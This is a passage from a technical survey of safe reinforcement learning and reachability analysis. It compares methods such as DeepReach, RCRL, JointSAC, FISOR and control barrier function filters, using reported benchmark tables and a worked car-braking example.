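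Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, get a contraction from the way they divide up time. They cut a finite horizon into slices and start from V = g in the last one. The value in slice i then satisfies

Vᵢ(s) = min{ g(s), (1 − β) Vᵢ₊₁(s) + β · max over a of Vᵢ(s′) },

where s′ is the state after a short move. Training runs backwards, so Vᵢ₊₁ is already known, and only the part with weight β contains unknown values. If Δ₁ is the time between slices and Δ₂ the duration of the move, then β = Δ₁/(Δ₁ + Δ₂), which is always below 1.

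Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution converges to the true, undiscounted value as both time steps shrink to zero. Their bound on the effect of network errors depends strongly on β. If each fit within a slice is off by at most 0.01 and the policy picks the best action for the current estimate, the bound on the policy's final error is 0.04 for β = 0.5 but 1.8 for β = 0.9. Sampling cannot verify the 0.01 limit at every state, so the theorem does not certify a particular trained network.

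The training procedure is also conservative. For each state, it simulates a run under the current policy and takes as the target the smaller of two estimates, one from the recursion and one from the run. The target is therefore positive only if both estimates are. The method requires known dynamics, and its equations do not include a disturbance.

### DeepReach

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a single network V(s, t) to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. At random states and times, the algorithm computes the network's slopes, inserts them into the equation and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. It needs the equations of motion and a known margin that defines the failure set, but no example solutions. The network's slopes must be accurate as well as its values. A later variant adds training targets from model predictive control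 (MPC), a planner that simulates possible action sequences.

A small mismatch at the sampled points doesn't guarantee a correct value. Lee and colleagues trained the original DeepReach and three other methods on a vertical drone simple enough to solve on a grid, a 13-dimensional quadrotor, and a 40-dimensional network in which one "publisher" influences 39 "subscribers". One of the other methods, Steer2Reach, picks its training states along simulated trajectories. The table shows each method's results at the learning rate that gave it the best overall accuracy. The first three numeric columns give the share of states that the method classified as safe but from which its own controller failed.

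| Method | Drone | Quadrotor, 13 dimensions | Network, 40 dimensions | Boundary with the wrong number of curves, 40 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.38% | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% of slices |
| DeepReach with MPC | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% of slices |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58% | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% of slices |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% of slices |

On the drone, the original DeepReach converged to a physically impossible solution in which almost every state was safe. Training with the MPC targets largely fixed this and gave the lowest error rates on the other two systems.

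The last column, however, shows errors in the learned boundary. Lee and colleagues cut 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-dimensional space and compared the learned boundary with the exact one. DeepReach with MPC produced the wrong number of boundary curves in 72 of them, and no boundary at all in 9. These slices fill almost none of the space, so the mistakes barely show up in a random sample of a million states.

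None of the trained networks comes with a guarantee for every state.

### Training against an adversary

ISAACS, which Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac introduced in 2023, trains two policies against each other. One picks actions to avoid failure, and the other, the adversary, picks disturbances to cause it. A third network learns the value of the game. The method needs a simulator and bounds on the disturbance, but not the system's equations or their gradients. Its weakness is that the learned value reflects only the disturbances the adversary has discovered, so a dangerous state can look safe if the adversary misses the disturbances that would cause failure.

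Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, identify another problem. The two policies and the value all change at once, so each learns from targets that keep moving, and errors build up over long horizons. Their own method gives training a fixed starting point:

1. Divide a finite horizon into windows and train the last one first, where V = g at the final step.
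2. At each sampled state, simulate the highest and the lowest setting of one control while keeping the others fixed. Keep the setting that leads to the higher value. Do the same for each disturbance, but keep the one that leads to the lower value.
3. Train one network to imitate these choices and another to predict the resulting worst margin.
4. Correct the values with longer simulated runs, penalising states wrongly called safe more heavily. Then freeze the window and use it as the end point for the one before.

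If the controls and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly, the best action in continuous time is always an extreme one, so testing only the extreme settings works. With 39 controls, the second step takes 78 evaluations of the value network, while trying every combination of extremes would take about 550 billion. In discrete time the best action may lie between the extremes, so the method does not converge to the exact optimum, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

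They compared the method with DeepReach with MPC and with ISAACS on two tasks. In one, a 13-dimensional quadrotor had to fly through a gate without breaking its speed limits. In the other, the publisher-subscriber network, enlarged to 80 dimensions, had to reach a target. The false positive rate is the share of states leading to failure that the method accepted. The false negative rate is the share of states leading to success that it rejected.

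| Method | False positives, quadrotor | False negatives, quadrotor | False positives, 80 dimensions | False negatives, 80 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach with MPC | 1.95% | 78.40% | 2.12% | 0.00% |
| ISAACS | 67.67% | No run succeeded | 25.58% | 78.70% |
| Gradient-free method | 0.14% | 20.44% | 2.10% | 0.01% |

The quadrotor is a more informative test than the 80-dimensional network. The network breaks down into simple parts, which is why an exact solution exists to compare against, and DeepReach does about as well on it. ISAACS did poorly in both tests, but the results come from researchers presenting a rival method.

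The quadrotor fails from about 95% of random starting states, mostly because gravity makes it break a speed limit, so even a false-positive rate of 0.14% is less reassuring than it looks. Roughly 3.5% of the states that the method calls safe are false positives.

The opposite distortion appeared in a task where two cars had to pass in a narrow gap. Feng and colleagues started every run from a state known to be safe, and the policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. The method had classified all of these states as safe, so every failing state was a false positive and the reported false positive rate was 100%.

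They also used a statistical test to find a part of each learned safe set in which at most 1% of states lead to failure, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. For the quadrotor, this part covered 3.65% of the state space with the gradient-free method and none of it with the other two. The test limits the probability of failure from a state chosen at random from that part, so it does not guarantee that the invariant holds from every state in it.

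### Values learned from images

The same method works with images. Feng and colleagues trained a value function for a small racing car on 128-by-128-pixel overhead images of the track, together with the car's speed, steering angle and other readings. They used 20 simulated tracks for training, then used the value function to override a badly tuned controller. On three new tracks, the car had no collisions in 50 runs of 40 seconds, though the true failure rate could still be about 6%. The controller alone crashed in 48% of runs.

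A real car then completed 10 laps without a collision at up to 1.5 metres per second. Motion-capture cameras around the room measured its position, and a laptop drew the overhead picture from a map, so the experiment tested the value function with nearly perfect perception rather than with a camera that might miss an obstacle.

Other researchers learn values in a latent space, where a pretrained network compresses camera images into a shorter list of numbers. The list has to contain everything that safety depends on. For example, a single photograph of the car at d = 3 doesn't show whether its speed is 3, which is safe, or 4, which is not. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) addressed this problem for two-armed robots in *CrossSafe* by adding the velocity of each moving part to the image features. They trained a single value function on four robots and tested it on a fifth with different arms.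 On the fifth robot, the value function reduced the original policy's collision rate, and training on four robots gave better results than training on one. The method needs depth cameras at known positions and a geometric model of each robot.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), the user writes the safety rule as a sentence. A vision-language model turns the images, the sentence and the robot's joint readings into 2,048 numbers, so the same scene can have different values under different rules. The learned filter reduced violations on three robot-arm tasks and partly worked for rules that were not in the training data. Like CrossSafe, the filter has no guarantee, because the features and the learned value can be wrong.

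The safety margin is harder to define here. Distance to an obstacle works for collisions but not for spilling a drink or destabilizing a stack of blocks. One option the paper considers is to ask a vision-language model whether a picture shows a failure and turn the answer into a positive or negative constant. The researchers tested eleven such models on observations from 5,000 simulated trajectories, about 89% of which contained a violation.

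A margin with only two values makes discounting more of a problem. Both of these latent-space methods use Fisac's discounted targets. If g is 1 in every acceptable state and −1 in every failure, a state from which failure is unavoidable in n steps has the discounted value

1 − 2γⁿ.

This is negative only while γⁿ is above one half. With γ = 0.9, a perfectly trained network gives the right sign up to 6 steps before the failure. With γ = 0.99, it does so up to 68 steps before, which is 3.4 seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second. If a failure becomes unavoidable earlier than that, the network gives a positive value at first. The language-conditioned filter accepts an action only if its value is above a small positive threshold, which extends the warning time slightly, to at most 79 steps with γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1.

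## Training a task policy under a reachability constraint

A policy that always maximises the reachability value is as safe as possible but does nothing else. A car at rest at d = 10 has a value of 10 if it stays still and less if it moves, so it never moves. A policy with a task can instead maximise reward under a weaker condition, that the smallest margin along its own trajectory is at least zero.

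The condition uses the value of one particular policy π,

V^π(s) = min{ g(s), V^π(s′) },

where s′ is the next state under π. There is no maximum over actions. If π accelerates from rest at d = 10 to speed 3 and then brakes fully, the car stops 1 unit from the wall. Its value is 1, so it satisfies the constraint and still covers 9 units.

During training, the policy and its safety value depend on each other, so an error in one can spread to the other. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they deal with this.

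### A price for every state

Yu and colleagues introduced Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL) in 2022. From starting states in the viability kernel, the policy maximises reward subject to V^π(s) ≥ 0. From starting states outside the kernel, where no policy can keep the invariant, it ignores reward and maximises V^π(s).

Plain Lagrangian training puts a single price on average cost. RCRL has a constraint for every starting state, so it needs a price for every state, and a neural network λ(s) supplies it. The policy maximises the average over states of

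(reward from s) + λ(s) · V^π(s).

The multiplier λ(s) rises while V^π(s) is negative and falls while it is positive. For the car at rest at d = 10, the multiplier can fall to zero. At d = 4 and v = 3, it has to be high enough to make braking better than accelerating. At d = 2 and v = 3, every policy has a negative value, so the multiplier keeps rising until safety outweighs any reward. RCRL therefore doesn't need to know the kernel in advance, but the multiplier must be capped. Yu and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the correct one as the cap grows.

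Unlike the multiplier for an expected-cost limit of zero, λ(s) can come down again, because a safe trajectory can have a positive reachability value.

RCRL updates its value networks fastest, so that their estimates describe the current policy. It updates the policy network more slowly and the multiplier network slowest of all. Yu and colleagues prove that training then converges almost surely to a locally optimal policy, assuming deterministic dynamics, finitely many states and actions, and smooth networks. They acknowledge that practical problems don't meet all of these assumptions.

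In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitude range. The RCRL policy followed the circle closely where it could and stayed within the range. A policy trained with a hand-designed safety function also stayed within the range, but only by flying horizontally. On Safety Gym tasks with 76 or 112 inputs, RCRL had the lowest violation rate of the methods compared.

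### Recovering after a violation

RCRL can behave badly outside the kernel because V^π depends only on the worst moment. Suppose a robot is 2 metres inside a forbidden zone. Its worst margin is −2 whether it leaves at once or moves to 1 metre inside and stays there forever, so RCRL's objective doesn't favour leaving.

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a method called RESPO. In states where a violation is unavoidable, RESPO minimises the discounted sum of damage, which makes leaving those states better than staying. They prove that, in a deterministic system, the optimal policy returns to the kernel whenever possible, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

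RESPO also handles random dynamics. It estimates φ(s), the probability of a future violation, from the recursion

φ(s) = 1 in the failure set, and φ(s) = E[φ(s′)] elsewhere.

Let φ\* be this probability under the policy that does the least damage. RESPO weights reward by 1 − φ\* and damage by φ\*. On the icy road, a car touching the wall at speed 1 has φ\* = 0.1, so reward gets a weight of 0.9. The constraint only requires the policy to avoid damage with probability 1 − φ\*, so RESPO doesn't guarantee an invariant in a random system.

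In practice, RESPO multiplies φ(s′) by a discount factor to make training converge, so it underestimates the probability of distant violations. RESPO also returns to a zero-cost constraint, so its multiplier can only rise. Ganai and colleagues found that if the estimate of φ was learned too slowly, the multiplier could grow so large that the policy earned little reward.

With suitable learning rates, RESPO generally achieved higher reward than the other constrained methods while keeping violations low. On one navigation task, RCRL achieved slightly higher reward but had over three times as many violations. In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. RESPO kept them off the walls throughout, but they sometimes violated a hard limit on how close they could get to each other.

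### Multipliers that swing

Later work keeps RCRL's formulation but solves it differently. Li and colleagues use it in *Safe Score Matching* to train diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also uses the set of states from which the current policy stays safe, again for deterministic systems.

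In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why multiplier networks are unstable. Like a single multiplier, a network reacts late and overshoots, but it also has two problems that a single multiplier doesn't. Raising the multiplier in a dangerous state also raises it in safe states nearby. And once the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, training on other states can undo the increase there, so the policy may return to that state.

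Their method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and acts immediately, without waiting for the multiplier. It also computes a target for each state and trains the network to match it. If the reachability value measures safety, the target is

max{ 0, λ(s) − ρV^π(s) },

where ρ is the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and that every policy in the limit is safe and optimal. In their experiments, training was more stable and the policies were both safer and better rewarded than those of earlier methods.

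### One value for reward and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues remove the multiplier in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026). They combine reward and safety in a joint value Q, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q under the worst disturbance.

The method first needs the safety value S of the current policy. It uses Fisac's discounted recursion, with the margin multiplied by a scale K:

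S(s, a, w) = (1 − γ)Kg(s) + γ min{ Kg(s), E[S(s′, a′, w′)] }.

Here a′ is the current policy's next action and w′ is the adversary's next disturbance. The joint value is

Q(s, a, w) = (1 − γ) min{ r, Kg(s) } + γ min{ r + E[max over a′ of min over w′ of Q(s′, a′, w′)], S(s, a, w) },

where r is the reward for the current step.

The run continues with probability γ, in which case the score is the smaller of the future reward and the safety value S. When S is large, Q is the ordinary discounted reward. When the policy is heading for failure, S is negative, which makes Q negative however much reward the policy would collect. Rewards are never negative in this method, so a safe action scores at least zero and is preferred to an unsafe one.

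If the car is at d = 4 and v = 3, with γ close to 1, accelerating gives a worst margin of −6, so Q is about −6K. If the car brakes fully, it travels 3 more units and stops 1 unit from the wall, so Q is about the smaller of 3 and K. With K = 1, the safety value limits Q to about 1, while any K above 3 lets Q reflect the full reward. If the car rolls on to touch the wall, it earns 4 but its margin is 0, so its joint value is about 0 for every K, and the method avoids the edge of the safe set even when the edge is safe.

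### Two learning speeds

The definition is circular, because S evaluates the current policy, the policy comes from Q, and Q depends on S. The update for S is a contraction when the policy is fixed, and so is the update for Q when S is fixed. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can switch the best action and make S jump.

Rao and colleagues therefore update S faster than Q. In their theory, the ratio of Q's step size to S's shrinks to zero, so the policy is almost fixed while S adjusts to it. If two actions tie, S may move between the safety values of several policies, and the proof averages over all the values S can take.

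### What the invariance theorem proves

The theorem is about a set of safe Q-functions rather than a set of states. A safe Q-function assigns a value of at least 0 to every action that keeps the system in the kernel under all disturbances. It assigns every other action a value of at most −κ under some disturbance, where κ is a fixed positive number. A policy that picks the action with the highest worst-case value therefore keeps the system in the kernel.

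Rao and colleagues prove that if learning starts within a small distance ε₀ of this set, the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t), where t is learning time. If learning starts in the set, it stays there, and the policy at each moment of learning would then keep the system in the kernel almost surely, under every sequence of disturbances.

The proof has two cases, one for safe actions and one for unsafe actions. Suppose every safe action's value is at least −ε. A safe action leads to a state that also has a safe action, and rewards are nonnegative, so the update raises the lower bound to −γε. For an unsafe action, the safety value S is negative enough to keep the updated value at or below −κ. Each update target is therefore closer to the safe set than the old Q-function was.

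The result needs several assumptions:

1. There are finitely many states, actions and disturbances.
2. The estimates of the update targets are right on average, the learned values stay bounded, and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates.
3. For every action that can leave the kernel, the safety value before scaling is at most −σ under some disturbance, for a fixed σ above zero.
4. The scale K is at least ((1 − γ)R + κ)/(γσ), where R is the largest reward per step.
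5. Learning starts in the safe set of Q-functions or within ε₀ of it.

The third assumption can fail because of discounting. At d = 9 and v = 4, the car is in the kernel, but if it holds its speed, it reaches d = 5 and v = 4, where it can no longer avoid a crash. With γ = 0.9 and full braking from then on, holding the speed has a safety value of +0.86, so the assumption is false. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.80.

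The last assumption is also demanding, because nothing ensures that a network with random initial weights starts near a safe Q-function, and the theorem doesn't show that training would bring it there. The theorem also describes an idealised, continuous version of learning, which the actual noisy updates follow only in the long run.

A further theorem shows that the method finds the best safe policy if learning ends up within ε₀ of the safe set and K is at least

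(2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)δ),

where δ is the smallest safety value of any safe policy in the kernel. This K can be far larger than the one that safety needs. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and κ, σ and δ all equal to 0.1, safety needs a K of about 1.1 and the best reward needs 1,010. For the car δ is 0, because the kernel includes touching the wall, so no finite K is enough. Rao and colleagues show that the lost reward still shrinks to zero as K grows, if staying slightly further from the edge costs little.

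An experiment on a system small enough for an exact table, with 60,379 states, confirmed the effect of K. A moving point had to stay within 1 unit of the origin but earned the most reward at 1.2 units. With K = 20,000, the joint policy matched the best safe policy. It fell short by 0.54 on average with K = 10,000 and by 5.6 with K = 1,000. Simple masking, which picks the allowed action with the highest unconstrained task value, fell short by only 0.30. None of these policies broke the safety rule. So when the exact kernel is available, the joint policy improves on simple masking only if K is very large.

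### JointSAC on eleven tasks

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks and call the result JointSAC. It builds on ISAACS and on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks. In three, the robot must stay upright, and in the other eight it must also obey a speed limit. An adversary pushes on the robot's body throughout.

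JointSAC was compared with a safety filter and three methods that limit expected cost, all with a limit of zero. The safety filter overrides a task policy when its next action looks unsafe. PCPO, one of the cost-limiting methods, improves the reward and then projects the policy back onto the cost limit. Every method was trained five times, and each trained policy was run 300 times, for 1,500 runs per method on each task. Each cell of the table gives the average reward, followed by the average number of unsafe steps per run.

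| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,374 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 / 0.00 | 1,000 / 0.00 | 35 / 1.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0.00 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 850 / 0.01 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| Ant, speed limit, v0 | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | −1,510 / 0.04 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |
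| Ant, speed limit, v1 | 941 / 0.00 | 633 / 0.00 | −2,916 / 0.38 | 63 / 1.03 | 582 / 0.97 |
| Cheetah, speed limit, v0 | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 453 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Cheetah, speed limit, v1 | 2,238 / 0.00 | 1,152 / 0.00 | 422 / 0.00 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |
| Hopper, speed limit, v0 | 1,056 / 0.00 | 974 / 0.00 | 937 / 0.90 | 1,016 / 1.38 | 1,046 / 17.06 |
| Hopper, speed limit, v1 | 1,329 / 0.02 | 1,001 / 0.00 | 1,039 / 0.01 | 1,274 / 4.11 | 1,027 / 0.00 |
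| Walker, speed limit, v0 | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 640 / 0.22 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 462 / 0.76 |
| Walker, speed limit, v1 | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 829 / 0.11 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03. Apart from the pendulum, where three methods were nearly perfect, every method that got more reward than JointSAC also had more unsafe steps. The safety filter came closest to matching JointSAC's safety. It also had a cost of 0.00 on seven tasks, but it got less reward than JointSAC on ten of the eleven tasks.

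JointSAC still broke the rule on four tasks. Its cost of 0.03 on Hopper means about 45 unsafe steps in 1,500 runs. A fall ends a Hopper run, so if each fall counts as one unsafe step, the robot fell in about 3% of runs. The researchers chose K separately for each task, as the largest value that caused no violations or instability, and kept the pushes below the level at which every method often failed. The costs were therefore measured on well-tuned policies under moderate disturbances.

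The finite-state proof doesn't carry over to these policies. Rao and colleagues state that approximation with neural networks breaks strict forward invariance. Other assumptions also fail. JointSAC's joint value learns at half the speed of its safety value, but the theory needs the ratio of those speeds to shrink to zero. K ranged from 200 to 1,200 because larger values could make training unstable.

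### Learning from recorded data

If trial and error is too dangerous, a policy can learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, propose a method for this called FISOR. They report that RCRL is severely unstable because it trains its policy and values together, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) raises the same concern about joint training. FISOR splits the work into three parts:

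1. Learn the reachability value of the best policy that the data support.
2. Learn which actions lead to high reward.
3. Train a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions, with different weights. In states with a non-negative safety value, it favours safe actions with high reward. In the other states, it favours actions that reduce the violation.

The safety value doesn't depend on the policy that FISOR is training, so errors in the policy can't feed back into it.

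Computing the value requires a maximum over actions, but the network's estimates for actions that never occur in the data can be badly wrong. FISOR avoids using these estimates through expectile regression, which fits one number to the values of the recorded actions but gives more weight to the higher values. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a value of 1 and half have −1. With a weight of 0.9 on the higher value and 0.1 on the lower, the fitted value is 0.8, close to that of the best action. If only 1% of the actions have a value of 1 and the rest have −1, the fitted value is −0.83, and the state looks unsafe although a safe action exists. This may help explain why FISOR rejected 5.5% of the safe states in the Dubins car comparison.

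Zheng and colleagues report that FISOR was the only method to meet the safety criterion on every task in DSRL, a benchmark of recorded robot and driving data. It also earned the highest reward on most of the tasks.

### Data with few violations

FISOR needs recorded failures. If every recorded state has a positive margin, the smallest margin along any recorded trajectory is also positive, so nothing in the data makes the learned value negative anywhere. Monotone Viability Learning has the same weakness, because no pass removes a state if the data contains no violations.

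Such data are common because the people who collect them try to avoid accidents. An operator may stop a robot just before it hits something. The recording then ends in a state like d = 2 and v = 3, which doesn't count as a failure even though a crash is certain unless someone steps in.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with simulated failures. Their method, PROCO, works as follows:

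1. A large language model reads a description of the safety rule and writes code that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule.
2. PROCO checks the code against up to 100 recorded unsafe steps, if there are any, and against the safe data. It asks for a new version if the code misses an unsafe step or labels too many or too few safe states as unsafe.
3. Several neural networks learn the dynamics from the recorded data.
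4. PROCO simulates short runs from recorded states, adds noise to the actions, and keeps the runs that end in a predicted failure.
5. It trains the safety value on the recorded and simulated steps. For simulated steps, it uses the most pessimistic of the learned models.

Xue and colleagues prove that every state from which failure is unavoidable gets a negative value if γ is close enough to 1. They assume that such states lead to failure within some fixed number of steps, and that the true dynamics are always among the predictions of the learned models. The second assumption rarely holds in practice. When it doesn't, the guarantee weakens as the model error and the number of steps to failure grow. A stricter label helps because it shortens the simulation needed to reach a predicted failure.

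FISOR was tested with and without PROCO on 17 tasks, after all unsafe data had been removed except for 100 unsafe steps per task, which were kept for checking the code. The safety criterion allows 10 unsafe steps per episode. FISOR alone met it on none of the tasks, and FISOR with PROCO met it on 15. Adding PROCO reduced the average cost from about 107 unsafe steps per episode to 6, but it also reduced the average normalised reward from 0.50 to 0.14. Only two tasks had a cost of 0.00 with PROCO, so most of the policies that met the criterion still violated the invariant.

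PROCO's advantage over FISOR depends on how scarce unsafe data are. Xue and colleagues put back 10%, 20%, 50% and then all of the unsafe data. PROCO was much safer than FISOR when unsafe data were scarce. With all the data, PROCO was still safer but earned less reward.

### Safety while the policy is still learning

Most of the guarantees so far apply only once training has finished. Yu and colleagues point out that RCRL explores the edge of the safe set and so causes more violations early in training. Ganai and colleagues leave violations during training as an open problem. Rao and colleagues say that safety throughout training would need a safe starting policy and a safe way to explore, neither of which their method assumes. Violations during training matter mainly when a real robot learns by trial and error, because crashes in a simulator do no damage.

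*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a filter meant to keep the system out of the failure set during training. This target is weaker than an invariant because the system only has to avoid failure with high probability and over a finite horizon. Learning from recorded data causes no new violations, but collecting the data may have caused some, and the policy can still fail when it first runs.

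If no violation is allowed, the learner needs some knowledge of the system before it starts. Suppose two possible systems fit everything the learner has observed, but in one of them an untried action leads to failure. The learner cannot tell them apart from the data, so it can try the action only if its prior knowledge rules out the dangerous system.

In practice, this means knowing three things:

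- which states are failures, so that the learner never has to enter one to find out
- a set of safe starting states, with a policy that keeps the system there
- a limit on how much an untried action can differ from those already tried

Suppose we don't know how well the car's brakes work. We know that the car is safe at rest, and that each extra unit of speed adds at most 5 units to its stopping distance. From rest at d = 10, it can safely accelerate to speed 1, because it will then have 9 units left and need at most 5. It brakes and stops without moving any further, so speed 2 can need at most 5 units. Starting again from d = 9, the car reaches speed 2 at d = 6, brakes, and stops after 1 unit. Speed 3 might therefore need 6 units. The car is now at rest at d = 5, so it can't test speed 3 until someone moves it back.

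Without the limit of 5 units, the car could never safely leave its starting state. If the limit were wrong, the car could crash even while following the procedure correctly. If the brakes behaved randomly, the procedure would also need a bound on their variation, because one measurement wouldn't determine the stopping distance.

A learner that starts with a conservative estimate of which actions are safe can still fail during training. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani and colleagues gave a learner such an estimate for a simple simulated hovercraft. The learner followed its usual policy wherever the estimate allowed, and updated the estimate from the results. After 20 episodes and 196 samples, it was safe in nearly the whole kernel. But it had failed four times, the last time in episode 15, because its estimate could grow past the true limit and only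 a failure would correct it. They note that the guarantee holds only if the estimate always stays inside the true safe set.

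## Building the invariant into the policy's output

A trained network can keep an invariant in most runs but break it in a few, as JointSAC did on four tasks. To avoid depending on how well training went, an engineer can add a safety filter, which checks every action before the system carries it out. The filter replaces or adjusts any action that would take the system out of a set of states known to be safe. It can also protect the system while the policy is still learning, provided the engineer has a safe set and a model of the dynamics from the start.

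### Accepting or replacing an action

The simplest filter needs a controlled invariant set and a backup policy that keeps the system inside it. At each step, the filter computes the next state under the proposed action. If that state is in the set, the filter keeps the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy's action.

Suppose the filter uses the viability kernel and the car is at d = 4 and v = 3, where only braking keeps it in the kernel. If the policy proposes to hold the speed, the filter brakes instead, and the car reaches d = 2 and v = 2. Holding the speed would have taken it to d = 1 and v = 3, which is outside the kernel.

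A car that starts in the set therefore never leaves it, whatever action the policy proposes, even if the policy is a network with random weights.

When a policy has only a few possible actions, a shield can remove the unsafe ones and leave the policy to choose from the rest. At speed 3, the car's shield allows braking when d is at least 3, holding the speed when d is at least 6, and accelerating when d is at least 10.

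Model predictive shielding (MPS), which Osbert Bastani introduced in 2021, is a filter that runs a simulation instead of storing the safe set. It accepts an action if a recovery policy can then return the system to a small set known to be safe, within a fixed number of steps and without failing on the way. At d = 4 and v = 3, one step at constant speed followed by full braking ends in a crash, so MPS brakes at once.

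These filters leave the policy's actions unchanged until the last moment and then replace them completely. Choi and colleagues point out that this switching often makes the motion jerky. Always following the reachability value's best policy would avoid the switching, but a car at rest would then never move, as described earlier.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) makes the intervention gradual by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. It is a smooth function h that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. At every state in the set, at least one available action must satisfy

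∇h(s) · f(s, a) ≥ −α h(s).

Here f is again the state's rate of change, so the left side is the rate at which h changes under action a. The constant α is positive. If h starts at 8 and α is 0.5 per second, h cannot fall below 8e^(−0.5t) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

Take a car that can brake at up to 5 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable function is h = d − v²/10. The inequality then limits the car's acceleration to at most

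5(αh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s and with α = 0.5, the car may hold its speed when it is 30 metres from the wall. At 20 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. An accept-or-replace filter would let it accelerate until it barely had room to stop.

If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the inequality is linear in the action. The filter can then project the proposed action onto the closest allowed one by solving a quadratic program at every step. Choi and colleagues note that this is fast enough for real-time use even in high-dimensional systems.

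Finding a valid h is harder than using one. The distance d alone doesn't work for this car, because its rate of change is −v regardless of how the driver uses the pedals at that instant. The action appears only after differentiating d twice, so control theorists say that the constraint has relative degree 2. An h that ignores the braking limit can also fail, because the filter may require more braking than the car can produce, which leaves no allowed action. Choi and colleagues say that functions designed by hand often describe a set smaller than the viability kernel. Their function, the time-weighted reachability value described earlier, recovers the whole kernel for the chosen horizon and always leaves an allowed action inside it, but they compute it on a grid.

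For a policy that acts in steps, the corresponding condition is

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s),

with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, this is the simple check that the next state is in the set. Smaller values make the filter act earlier. For the car in whole-number steps, h = d − v(v − 1)/2, which is 7 at d = 10 and v = 3. With κ = 1 the car may accelerate, although this uses up all 7 units. With κ = 0.5 it must keep at least 3.5, so it can only hold its speed or brake.

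Some methods use a CBF to train the policy rather than to filter its actions. *NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds the step-by-step condition to the training objective, with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. It learns a model of the dynamics and can handle constraints that don't fit a quadratic program. It reduced violations in the experiments, but because nothing corrects the network's final output, a badly trained policy can still leave the safe set.

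### A safe set from a backup policy

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Kai Yun, Zeyang Li and Navid Azizan start from a small set that is easy to certify and use a learned backup policy to enlarge it. Their method, PS2-RL, avoids constructing h by hand.

The small set, called the base set, surrounds a state in which the system can remain, such as a drone hovering well below a ceiling. Near that state the dynamics are almost linear, so standard control theory provides a simple controller and an ellipsoid that the system never leaves while that controller is running. For a quadrotor hovering at 2 metres under a 3-metre ceiling, the ellipsoid allows heights up to 2.49 metres. The ellipsoid is also small enough that the controller never commands more thrust or rotation than the motors can deliver.

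In the first phase of training, a neural network learns to return the system to the base set quickly and without failure, using the safe-arrival reward described earlier. The backup policy uses this network outside the base set and the simple controller inside it.

The backup policy implies a larger safe set, which contains every state from which it reaches the base set within a time T without failing on the way. In symbols, it is the set of states where

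h(s) = min{ smallest g along the backup trajectory, h_B at its end }

is zero or positive, where h_B is the function that describes the base set. This set is controlled invariant. If the system follows the backup policy for a moment, the rest of the trajectory still leads safely to the base set, where the simple controller keeps it. No one has to compute or store the set, because one simulation shows whether a state belongs to it.

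In the car and wall example, suppose the base set is standing still and the backup policy is full braking. With T = 4 steps, the implied set is the whole kernel. With T = 2, it contains only states with speeds up to 2, because a faster car can't stop within two steps. If the backup policy accelerated instead of braking, the set would shrink to states where the car is already at rest. A bad backup policy therefore restricts the car's movement more, but the car remains safe.

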